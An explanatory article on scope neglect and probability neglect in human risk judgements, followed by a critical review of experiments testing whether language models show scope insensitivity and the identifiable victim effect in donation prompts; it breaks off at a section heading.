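# Scope neglect and probability neglect in language models' reasoning about catastrophes

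## How people misjudge the size and probability of disasters

Scope neglect and probability neglect are two errors in how people respond to risk. Scope neglect, also called scope insensitivity, means responding too little to the size of an outcome, such as the number of people a disaster would kill. Probability neglect means responding to how bad an outcome is while largely ignoring how likely it is. Psychologists and economists have studied both for decades, mostly with surveys that ask how much someone would pay to prevent some harm. Researchers now ask language models similar questions. These models learn from enormous collections of human writing, which contain both the errors and textbook explanations of them, so it is hard to predict which a model will reproduce.

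The usual standard is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one in ten chance of 50 deaths, and otherwise none, gives five expected deaths. Doubling either the number of people at risk or the probability doubles the expected deaths. Scope neglect means that people respond too little to changes in the number at risk, and probability neglect means that they respond too little to changes in the probability.

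### Scope neglect

In the best-known demonstration of scope neglect, a team of economists in 1991 told shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta about migratory waterfowl that land in open ponds of waste oil and die. The shoppers wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, for wire nets over the ponds that would prevent the deaths. One group read that about 2,000 birds died in the ponds each year, another read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, as Yudkowsky reports in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). The median was $25 in all three groups.

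A hundred times as many birds raised the average payment by a tenth. The study had weaknesses, though. The questionnaire also gave the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million birds on that migration route, so anyone who read only the shares saw three small and rather similar figures. Answers also varied widely within each group, and the economists set aside 29% of them as protests, outliers or answers without a number. These problems could obscure a modest effect of scale, but not one anywhere near proportional to the number of birds.

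People are similarly insensitive to scope when human lives are at stake. Yudkowsky cites a survey by Carson and Mitchell on chlorinated drinking water, in which making the risk of death 600 times larger raised the amount people would pay from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of about four. Baron and Greene varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect.

The best-supported explanation for scope neglect, from Kahneman and colleagues, is that the question makes people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers. Their feeling about that picture mostly determines how much they will pay, and the number of birds adds only a little. Another explanation is that people are buying moral satisfaction, so they pay until they feel they have done their part, and that amount depends on the person rather than the birds. Or people may have a rough amount in mind for "the environment"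 and give it in answer to any environmental question.

Psychophysical numbing is the tendency to give each additional life less weight as the number of lives at risk grows. If people value lives on a roughly logarithmic scale, as Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggested, an increase from 10 deaths to 100 feels as large as an increase from 10 million to 100 million. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one described person than to a group known only by numbers. The single oily bird suggests how this effect might work.

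People also get a feel for a number more easily when they can see its upper limit. Slovic and colleagues asked two groups to rate their support for new airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Support averaged 10.4 in the group told the equipment would save 150 lives and 13.6 in the group told it would save 98% of 150 lives, which is fewer lives. Seeing several options side by side also helps, because people can compare each number with the others. The term "framing effect" is narrower and covers only cases where people's answers change even though the facts stay the same, as when a doctor describes an operation by the 90 patients in 100 who survive it or by the ten who die.

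### Probability neglect, and its opposite

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named probability neglect. He writes in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when strong emotions are at work, "people tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood". The term also covers people who consider probability but respond to it far less than they should, for instance by treating a 1% chance of some harm as nearly equivalent to a 99% chance.

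His main exhibit comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Participants imagined an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome and stated what they would pay to stay out of it. For some the bad outcome was losing $20. For others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payments, as Sunstein gives them, were:

| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
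|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The expected cash losses are 20 cents and $19.80. People overpaid to avoid the small chance of losing money, but they clearly noticed the difference between the two chances, which they barely did with the shock. Whatever a shock is worth to someone, a chance 99 times larger should raise the price by more than three dollars. Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that outcomes that arouse strong emotion make probability weighting (the rule that turns a stated probability into its weight in a choice) depart further from the stated odds.

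A 1% chance is still far higher than the annual chance of most catastrophes. Sunstein tested smaller probabilities by asking 83 law students at the University of Chicago what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for some and 1 in 100,000 for others, and half of the students read a gruesome description of the disease. At the higher risk, the mean payment rose from $71 to $194 with the plain wording and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome wording. Payments were therefore 2.7 and 1.8 times as large, when they would have been about ten times as large if they had followed expected value. The difference between 2.7 and 1.8 was not statistically significant, so the experiment is decent evidence that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, but only a hint that fear weakens their response further.

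People may neglect probability even when they aren't afraid. In an insurance study by Kunreuther and colleagues, which Sunstein also describes, each person saw one risk, and the average premium people would pay was the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Most people have no sense of what any of these figures means on its own.

People also make the opposite mistake of treating a small probability as zero. When they decide whether to insure against an unlikely loss, their answers tend to fall into two groups. Below some threshold they pay little or nothing, and above it they pay far more than the expected loss. In another study, researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Sunstein counts this as probability neglect too, because the person sorts dangers into "safe" and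 "unsafe" without considering how likely they are.

For catastrophes, it is better to separate the two mistakes because they push policy in opposite directions. People who ignore the odds because the outcome is frightening will spend too much on an unlikely danger, while those who round the odds down to zero will spend nothing, however many people would die. A survey average can hide both mistakes if half the respondents pay a lot and half refuse to pay.

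### Getting the probability itself wrong

Participants in all of these experiments were given a probability. For real disasters, people seldom have one, so they must estimate it. One shortcut is availability, which means judging an event's frequency by how easily examples come to mind. This differs from probability neglect because a person who relies on availability does try to estimate how likely something is, but does so from memory.

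In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters pairs of causes of death and asked which killed more Americans, and how many times more. Only 42% of the students chose asthma over tornadoes, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only about a fifth of each group chose strokes, and the students on average thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes did. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Among causes that were equally common, they overestimated some, apparently the dramatic ones that newspapers often report. Telling people about these biases and instructing them to avoid them did not help.

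The evidence that people overestimate dramatic causes of death has since weakened. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) ran the statistical tests that the 1978 paper had left out and added two later replications, one German and one Swiss. The news media overreported dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people overestimated them only in the original American one. Together, the datasets gave moderate evidence that no such bias exists. The number of cases people could recall among their own relatives, friends and acquaintances did predict their judgements. Pachur compared rank orders, which cannot show whether people compress the range of frequencies, so the results don't address the general overestimation of rare causes. But the familiar claim that news coverage distorts people's sense of what kills people has less support than textbooks suggest. Language models have no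 relatives or friends to recall and rely instead on text, a good deal of which is news.

People can also make a conjunction error when a forecast comes as a story. This means rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone. "A and B" can't be more probable, since every case of A and B is also a case of A. In the standard example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken, and very bright, a philosophy graduate who worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability. As Yudkowsky recounts, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller".

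The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, but Tversky and Kahneman found the same kind of error in an experiment without that ambiguity. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which someone would roll 20 times, and let 125 students bet on a sequence, with a $25 prize if it turned up. About 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't win unless the shorter one does too, but it has more green in it and so looks more typical of a mostly green die.

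Experts make this error too. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group rated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and gave clearly higher figures. Conversely, people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several dangers will strike. If there are seven independent dangers with a 10% chance each, that chance is 52%. Yudkowsky points out that human extinction likewise has many possible causes, including some that nobody has thought of.

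### One comparison, worked through

Suppose a government can prevent only one of two risks. Risk A has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000 people, or 100 expected deaths. Risk B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 100 million, or 1,000 expected deaths. By this measure, B is ten times worse. The table shows how the two risks compare under different ways of weighing the numbers.

| What the person goes by | Risk A | Risk B | Which looks worse |
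|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 | 1,000 | B, 10 times |
| Probability only (complete scope neglect) | 0.01 | 0.00001 | A, 1,000 times |
| Probability times the base-10 logarithm of deaths (numbing) | 0.04 | 0.00008 | A, 500 times |
| Deaths only (complete probability neglect) | 10,000 | 100 million | B, 10,000 times |
| Expected deaths, with very small probabilities set to zero | 100 | 0 | A; B vanishes |

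A person who neglects probability ranks these two risks correctly, but only by luck. If B were a hundred times less likely, its expected deaths would drop to 10, well below A's 100, but a person who considers only how many people each disaster would kill would still rank B first. Someone who neglects both size and probability sees no difference between the two risks. Because these errors can offset each other, a correct ranking is weak evidence of how someone reached it, so a good experiment changes one number at a time.

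The other two errors distort the probability estimates before anyone compares the disasters. Suppose A is a flood in a valley that floods occasionally, and B is a pandemic from an engineered virus. If the last flood is fresh in memory, a resident might put the probability of A at 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, which gives 1,000 expected deaths and makes A and B look equal. Or suppose a briefing describes B as a theft from a particular laboratory, by a particular group, with a release at a busy airport. Each added detail can only lower the probability below 1 in 100,000. A reader who finds the story convincing and puts it at 1 in 1,000 would calculate 100,000 expected deaths.

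People can reasonably dispute using expected deaths to compare disasters. Killing 100 million people might wreck institutions that the survivors depend on, which would make B more than 10,000 times as bad as A if it happened. Some people would also rather be sure of preventing something than guard against a disaster that probably won't happen. But neither view justifies giving the same answer whatever the death tolls and probabilities are.

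### When a flat response is reasonable

A flat response is not always a mistake. One reason is that household budgets are limited. A household that pays $80 a year for 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 a year for 200,000 to stay proportional, and few could afford that. Limited budgets cannot fully explain the bird study, where half of the answers in every group were $25 or less and most people presumably could have paid more. But because of them, we should not expect payments to keep rising in proportion to the number at stake.

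Saving more lives can also bring diminishing returns. Someone who cares about preserving a population of 8.5 million waterfowl, and not about each bird, may think that losing 20,000 is little worse than losing 2,000. This is harder to argue about people, because the ten-thousandth victim of an earthquake loses as much as the first.

For studies of charity, the most important case is a gift whose effect does not depend on how many people are at risk. If $50 treats one patient, it does so whether the epidemic has a thousand victims or a million, so a donor who gives $50 in both cases has made no error. The donor should respond to the number of people the gift will save, but many experiments vary the number in need and leave the number saved unclear.

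Sunstein grants that an individual may sensibly treat a very low risk as zero, because nobody has the time or information to assess every small danger precisely. A government is in a different position. One person does best to ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will come to harm. When nobody can assign a probability to an outcome, preparing for the worst case may be a reasonable policy, though from the outside it can look like probability neglect.

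A flat response is therefore evidence of error only when the question rules out these other explanations. The question should state how many people the action will save, leave the respondent enough money to give more, and use probabilities that the respondent has reason to accept.

### Why global risks are the hard case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in the 2008 chapter that these errors matter most where the stakes are highest. People think about human extinction with the same minds they use for questions about oil ponds and bank tellers. Telling them that humanity's survival is at stake would not correct their mistakes, he argued, because they do not know how to reason better. Studies that pay people for correct answers, including one with prizes worth three months' salary, generally find that such biases remain.

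People also can't use experience to correct their estimates of global risks. They judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall examples, and no one has experienced human extinction, so they underestimate its probability. Similarly, people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they have seen as the worst possible. The death tolls in global catastrophes are also so large that people are already numb to further increases. Going from 10 million deaths to 100 million adds, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "one more zero on paper for our eyes to glaze over".

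The stated probabilities are also unreliable. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is worst at the extremes. In one experiment, people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. The "1 in 100,000" of Risk B deserves the same suspicion if it comes from an expert's intuition, and much less if it comes from good records or a well-tested model.

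Yudkowsky suggests that catastrophes beyond anything in recorded history, such as 500 million deaths or extinction, switch people into a different way of thinking, in which those who would never hurt a child say that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive. He calls this an anecdotal observation and says that no experiments on the psychology of existential risk yet existed. This is the weak point of the whole argument, which extends findings about birds, shocks and dice to the end of the world without any studies in between. The chapter also warns that showing a belief fits the pattern of some bias does not show that the belief is false, since the accuracy of an estimate of a pandemic's probability, for example, depends on facts about viruses.

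### Putting the questions to a language model

A researcher can test a model for these effects by writing a question as a prompt, the text that the model receives, and making several versions that differ in one number. The researcher gives the model each version in a separate conversation so that it can't see the others, just as each shopper in Atlanta saw only one count of dead birds. Because models usually choose each word partly at random, the researcher sends each prompt many times and averages the answers. A thousand runs are not equivalent to a thousand respondents, because they all come from one model and show how much its answers vary.

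Some difficulties arise only when testing models. Unlike a shopper, a model has no household budget unless the prompt supplies one, and it will never have to pay. Its dollar figure is therefore something between advice and a guess at what a person would say. The classic problems also appear throughout its training text, so a model that avoids the conjunction error on the Linda problem may have seen that problem before. Careful testers invent new people and new numbers for this reason.

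A base model, which is trained only to predict text, may not answer a direct question. If asked how much it would pay to save 2,000 birds, it may continue with the next item of a questionnaire. Researchers instead write a passage that stops where the answer belongs, then check which numbers the model predicts as likely to come next. This gives the closest available measure of the patterns in the training text.

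Developers then turn the model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on sample replies and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. This training could increase or reduce scope neglect, depending on whether the raters preferred replies that sympathized with a single victim or replies that did the arithmetic.

Reasoning models have had additional training in working through a problem at length before answering, and most leading chatbots can now do this. If a prompt gives the probability and size of both Risk A and Risk B, such a model will very probably multiply the two numbers for each risk and choose B, so this comparison is an easy test. A harder test mentions the number of people at risk only in passing, within a request for advice, and doesn't hint that a calculation is wanted.

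## Donations as the number of victims grows: an experiment on sixteen models

Charity experiments are a convenient way to put the Atlanta question to a language model, because the prompt can specify both the money and the victims. Raiyan (2026) did this in *Narrative over Numbers* with 16 models from nine organizations. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were new at the time, and several versions of Llama 3, an older model from Meta.

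Most of the ten experiments use a version of the same prompt. The model reads that it has just earned $5 for completing a survey and may give any part of it to Save the Children for relief from a food crisis in southern Africa and Ethiopia. It then reads a description of the victims, picks a whole number of dollars from $0 to $5, rates how upset and sympathetic it feels, and briefly explains its choice. Raiyan collected 51,955 usable answers, some at a temperature of zero and most at 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at zero the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

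In nine of the ten experiments, the prompt also described the model as a participant in a behavioural economics study and instructed it to answer "as a person would". Its donation may therefore reflect its own tendencies or its prediction of how people behave. Instructions of this kind can greatly change how much a model gives. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model dividing money with another player gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt cast it as generous and 22.1% when cast as selfish. Raiyan's instruction is much milder, but only the first experiment includes prompts without it.

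### Gifts to one child and to three million

One experiment set the number of hungry children in Mali at 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000. The average gift fell 28%, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million.

Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, but numbing alone would only slow the growth of gifts. Psychologists call an outright fall compassion fade. In the classic numbing experiment, as Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe it, people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. That experiment varied only the size of the crisis, whereas Raiyan's prompts don't give the number of lives saved.

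The number of children, on a logarithmic scale, explained only about 6% of the variation in gifts. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between models, since some gave nearly everything to everyone and others gave about $3. The number of children explained 33% of the variation in Llama 3 70B's gifts, but 0% for IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Granite gave $5 in almost every trial of another experiment, so it may have had no room to give more. Qwen did not give $5 that consistently, so its flat response is better evidence of scope neglect.

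The prompt about one victim describes "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the prompts with larger numbers refer to nameless children, so some of the fall in donations could come from losing the name and age. This probably doesn't explain all of the fall, because Raiyan describes the decline as roughly steady on the logarithmic scale, and losing those details would produce a single drop between one child and ten. Adding a comparison, such as that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium, raised donations a little at the two largest numbers but did not stop the decline.

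Another experiment compared one sick child with a group of eight. When the prompt gave each child a short biography, with details such as Rokia's two small braids or Moussa's love of football, the average gift was $3.60 for one child and $3.59 for eight. Without biographies, the averages were $3.33 and $3.13. Biographies therefore raised the average gift by 46 cents for the group and 27 cents for the single child. In the experiments on people that Raiyan adapted, Kogut and Ritov had found that identifying the victims raised donations only when there was one victim.

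Models also respond less than proportionally to other quantities. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose various sums of money, and every model's ratings rose much more slowly than the sums. Even for the most responsive model, ten times as much money made the rating only about 2.3 times as strong.

But models do respond to the number of lives when they have to weigh one number against another. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models dilemmas in which an action would save some people and sacrifice others. When the dilemma was presented as text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time if acting would sacrifice ten lives for each one saved, and about 60% of the time if it would save ten for each one sacrificed. Most models showed a similar pattern,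 although their responses often varied less with the numbers when the dilemma was presented as a picture.

### Whether the gift should grow at all

Giving the same amount to one child as to three million is not necessarily a mistake, since $5 presumably feeds the same number of children in either case. Giving less to the three million is harder to justify. Someone might argue that a famine affecting millions will attract other donors, though nothing in the prompts suggests this.

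The comparison of one child with eight would have been a better test if Raiyan had kept a detail from the human version, in which a single stated sum would pay for a drug that could save the one child or all eight. A dollar given to the group therefore did eight times as much good, and giving the same amount to both was a clear failure to respond to scope. Raiyan's version refers only to "adequate funding". If treating eight children costs eight times as much as treating one, a dollar does the same good in either case and the models' nearly identical gifts are correct. Raiyan calls the result "perfect quantity neglect", which is too strong because the question leaves open how much good a gift would do.

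Because of the $5 limit, the experiment could also detect only a slight increase in donations, even from a model that was very sensitive to the number of victims. A model that gives $4 to one child can give only $1 more to three million. The limit can't explain the fall, though, since the average gift to three million children left more than $2 unspent.

Raiyan's prompts include a catastrophe, three million starving children, but they contain no probabilities, and most offer only one cause to fund. The results are evidence that these models do not donate more when there are more victims. They are weak evidence about whether the same models would save ten people rather than a million, and the dilemma results suggest that most would not.

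### One described child against millions

Raiyan mainly studies the identifiable victim effect. Some prompts described Rokia, a desperately poor 7-year-old girl from Mali who might starve, or one of four similar children. Others gave only statistics, such as three million children short of food in Malawi and more than 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food aid. Both texts come almost directly from the experiments on people in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007).

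Across all the models, the described child received $4.06 on average and the statistical victims $3.79. This gap is equivalent to a Cohen's d of 0.22, which means that the averages differ by 0.22 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers vary.) Individual models differed far more than that, as these eleven show:

| Model | Described child | Statistical victims | Cohen's d |
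|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | -0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | -0.43 |
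| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | -0.85 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the maximum of $5 every time, so their effects of zero don't show that they value the two kinds of victim equally. When Raiyan left these two models out, the overall effect rose from 0.22 to 0.27. The limit may also hide part of the effect in Llama 3 70B Instruct and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always gave the described child the full $5 and might have given more.

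The results do not fully support Raiyan's conclusion that instruction-tuned models exaggerate the effect while reasoning models reverse it. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reason before they answer, but they have two of the largest effects. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reversal is five cents and is not statistically significant.

Several of the extreme figures also depend on the temperature. GPT-OSS-120B slightly favoured the statistical victims at zero (d = -0.39) but strongly favoured the described child at 0.7 (d = 2.64). GPT-5.2 moved in the opposite direction, from 0.44 to -1.57. If these models had a settled preference for one kind of victim, a little more randomness would weaken it but should not reverse it. Kimi K2.5 is at the top of the table, but an appendix lists only 35 trials for it, compared with 130 for most of the others, and its effect at zero temperature was only 0.20.

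Even 130 trials may contain much less information than 130 independent answers would. Nearly all the averages in that appendix are multiples of 20 cents, as they would be if Raiyan used five wordings for each kind of victim and a model gave the same whole-dollar answer to a given wording on every run. If so, a hundred trials at the higher temperature give little more information than ten. Such consistency also inflates Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the answers. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova and Hansson, 2025) found that estimates of effect size in simulated experiments of this kind are biased when temperature produces little variation in the answers. The dollar amounts are therefore a better guide than d to how strongly a model favours one victim.

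### What the descriptions add besides a face

Besides identifying a victim, the Rokia text includes a promise that the donation will go to her and improve her life. The statistical text lists hungry people without mentioning what a donation would do for them, so a model that chose donations only by their effectiveness might also favour Rokia.

The same problem affects research on people. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, pointed out that identifying a victim usually adds information, and people may respond to the information. In their experiments, choosing who would receive help, without revealing anything personal about that person, was enough to increase caring. Raiyan has no equivalent condition. The closest is an experiment that added details about a child one at a time. Adding an age raised the average gift by 38 cents, but adding the child's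 sex, name and home town lowered it to $3.27. Only the full story brought it back up, to $3.62. A name therefore did not increase giving on its own, and the increase came from something else in the story.

The effect was largest, with d between 0.99 and 1.26, in an experiment comparing children from the United States, Moldova and Mali. When the prompt described the victims rather than giving statistics, models gave an average of $4.08 to American children and $3.80 to Malian children. Gifts to statistical victims hardly varied by country. But the prompt invited the model to help pay for "the medical treatment described below", and the statistical versions describe no treatment. They mention only how many children are poor or ill, so lower donations are to be expected.

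Wording has similarly large effects in other tests of how models allocate aid. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models divided money among applicants, and typically gave $165 more to people whose need had structural causes than to people who had caused it themselves. When the prompt asked who was "most deserving of support", the gap rose to $381. The ranking of the models changed much less than the amounts did. Raiyan's ranking may also be stable across wordings, but the temperature results give some reason to doubt it.

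Models were also probably trained on the Rokia text, perhaps along with the finding that made it famous. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four models matched people's moral judgements on familiar scenarios, but hardly changed their ratings after small rewordings that altered the meaning. For example, people rated trapping stray cats as unethical and trapping rats as ethical, while the models rated both as unethical. Raiyan replaced Rokia's name with Moussa or Amina in some trials, but this does not make the text unfamiliar.

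### Llama 3 before and after instruction tuning

To find out where the effect comes from, Raiyan compared Llama 3 70B before and after instruction tuning. The effect was 0.47 in the base model and 1.38 in the instruction-tuned version, nearly three times as large. Raiyan attributes the increase to training on human ratings, in which raters may have preferred sympathetic replies.

In dollars, tuning barely changed the gap between Rokia and the statistical victims. The base model gave Rokia 86 cents more, and the tuned model gave her 99 cents more. At a temperature of 0.7, the only one at which the appendix lists this base model, the gaps were 75 and 80 cents. Cohen's d rose so much mainly because the tuned model's answers varied less. Tuning made Llama 3's donations larger for all the victims and more consistent, but there is little sign that it made the model favor Rokia more strongly over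 the millions. However, the tuned model gave Rokia the $5 maximum every time, so its gap might have been larger without that limit.

The smaller Llama 3 8B does not help settle the question, because its tuned version always gave $5 and its base version often failed to answer in the required format. One pair of models from 2024 is weak evidence for a general claim about the effects of instruction tuning. Raiyan acknowledges that the two versions also differ in other parts of their training.

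### Reasoning step by step

Step-by-step reasoning strengthened the identifiable victim effect. Raiyan had expected it to weaken the effect, because deliberation tends to make people less responsive to a single victim. The table gives the average gifts under four versions of the prompt.

| What the model had to think about first | Described child | Statistical victims | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
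| No instruction to reason | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation and the impact of the gift | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| The victims' feelings and suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | -0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised gifts to the described child, Rokia, by 26 cents and left gifts to the statistical victims unchanged. Reasoning about lives saved per dollar removed the gap between them, mostly by raising gifts to the statistical victims by 40 cents, and gifts to Rokia did not fall. By contrast, information about effectiveness seems to have little effect on how much people give. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman combined 416 results from 124 papers and found only a weak effect on giving (a correlation of 0.03) when experimenters varied how effective a donation was.

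Raiyan suggests that the effect is amplified because a model builds each sentence on the ones before it. Once it has started writing about Rokia's hunger, each step adds another sympathetic reason to give. This is plausible, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offers some indirect support, since it found that reasoning models shared more money with another player after researchers induced sadness in them. But Raiyan did not analyse what the models wrote while reasoning, and leaves the explanation for later work to check.

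Accumulating sympathy explains the results rather badly. If it were the cause, thinking about the victims' suffering should have widened the gap most, yet it widened the gap less than ordinary reasoning did. The instruction for ordinary reasoning was also not neutral, since it had the model consider the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. A model following that instruction would look for evidence that its gift would work, and only the Rokia text offers any. This alternative is no better tested than Raiyan's explanation and does not fully explain why lives per dollar had such a different effect, but it does show that the experiment cannot single out emotion as the cause.

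It is also unclear how much the models reasoned before choosing a donation. Every prompt specified an exact answer format, with the donation first and the explanation last. A model that followed it strictly would give its figure before writing any reasons, unless it had a separate space to reason in. This order also weakens Raiyan's finding that the models' reported distress accounts for about 27% of the effect of describing victims. The distress ratings came after the donation, so they may justify a choice the model had already made.

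### Teaching the bias, doing sums and comparing causes

Explaining the bias to the models did not help. Before some of the donation questions, Raiyan inserted a paragraph about research showing that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Gifts to the described child did not change, while gifts to the statistical victims fell by 18 cents, so the gap grew from 36 cents to 54. Raiyan presents this as a close match to the human result, but it is nearly the reverse. When Small and colleagues taught people about the bias, they gave less to the identified victim and no more to the others. Only the drop in total giving is the same. (A summary table in Raiyan's paper lists the lesson as reducing the effect from 0.35 to 0.19, which contradicts the detailed results. The 0.19 seems to be the size of the fall in gifts to statistical victims.)

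The fall may have happened because the models were playing a human participant and treated the paragraph stating that statistics seldom move people as a description of how to behave. Raiyan also reports that 94.5% of models could identify and define the effect, and concludes that they know about the bias but cannot act on it. But the models were asked whether they were aware of the identifiable victim effect and whether it had influenced them, and almost any model will say it is aware of the effect. Instructions also made little difference. The effect was 0.27 when the prompt called the bias irrational and told the model to be consistent and do the most good, compared with 0.30 and 0.35 when it only described the bias, and the differences were not statistically significant.

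Unrelated tasks had more influence. The effect was 0.08 after five arithmetic problems and 0.51 after five questions such as what the word "baby" makes you feel. Raiyan did not run this experiment without a preliminary task, so it is hard to tell how much arithmetic lowers the effect and how much the emotional questions raise it. Experiments with much the same prompt and no such task gave 0.14 and 0.15, which suggests that the emotional questions account for most of the difference. But the prompts without the lesson about bias gave about 0.35. Because the baseline varies this much between similar experiments, a change from 0.15 to 0.41 is weaker evidence than it seems.

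Raiyan also put both causes in the same prompt and let the models split the $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the millions affected. Raiyan says this halved the effect, but that figure comes from comparing average gifts across the separate and joint prompts. In the split itself, Rokia received $2.47, almost twice the $1.28 that went to the fund.

Raiyan recommends that organizations using models to allocate aid write prompts that ask about the number of beneficiaries and the impact per dollar. This is reasonable advice, since a prompt of this kind was the only reasoning instruction that closed the gap. But an instruction to maximize total welfare comes close to giving the model the answer, and the result doesn't show that models would consider total welfare in an ordinary conversation without being asked.

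### Whether people show the effect

Raiyan compares the models with people using a 2016 review, in which Lee and Feeley estimated the human effect for a single victim at a d of about 0.10. The models' average of 0.22 is about twice that, though the human effect may not exist.

Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated one of the experiments from *Sympathy and callousness* and found no effect of identifying the victim. FORRT's public catalogue of replications gives their estimate as zero to three decimal places, with identification explaining at most 0.3% of the variation. They also reanalysed the studies in Lee and Feeley's review and found signs that researchers had left null results unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the average correlation from 0.05 to 0.002. A close replication of Kogut and Ritov's comparison of one child with eight, with 1,835 Americans, also found no effect of number or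 identification on how much people would give. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

Reviews of fundraising research disagree about whether emphasizing individual beneficiaries increases donations. *What works to increase charitable donations* (2022), by Zorker and colleagues, drew on 21 systematic reviews and listed it among the best-supported ways to raise more money. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, summarizes a more recent review by Bekkers and colleagues, which reports that the effect failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before the results are known. The replications deserve more weight, because a review of reviews is affected by any bias in what researchers chose to publish.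 A single victim's story may still help in some appeals, but textbooks are probably wrong to describe the effect as large and reliable.

Describing the models as having inherited a human weakness is therefore misleading. If most people give about the same to Rokia as to victims described by statistics, a model that gives her a dollar more is not reproducing their behaviour. It may have learned from fundraising appeals and psychology papers how people are supposed to behave, especially when the prompt asks it to answer as a person would. Nobody appears to have repeated Raiyan's experiments. A useful replication would drop the instruction to answer as a person would, use unfamiliar stories, and state how many lives each gift would save.

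## Outcomes judged one at a time and side by side

Most of the donation prompts gave the model a single number of victims, with nothing to compare it to. Models may respond better to scale when they can see several numbers at once. An early hint came from the 2023 post *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?*, which reports an informal test of GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. The prompt described a problem that affects some percentage of a company's staff and makes each of them lose one day of work a week. The model had to suggest, as a gut reaction, what share of revenue the company might reasonably spend on solving it.

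When each question had its own chat, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer for every percentage above 25. Its answers also barely changed when the problem stopped the affected staff from working at all, which means five times as much lost work in a five-day week. Having the model state its reasoning first did not help, and the reasoning was often poor. But when the tester typed all the questions into one chat, starting with the smallest percentage, the suggested share kept rising with the size of the problem.

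The tester thought GPT-3.5 was keeping its answers consistent with one another. Asking the questions in rising order may also have encouraged rising answers. Giving the same answer regardless of the number of people wasn't clearly wrong, because the prompt didn't give the cost of a solution, and some solutions cost the same however many people they help. The test covered only one old model and a handful of answers, so it is mainly of historical interest.

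### Losses rated alone and in a list

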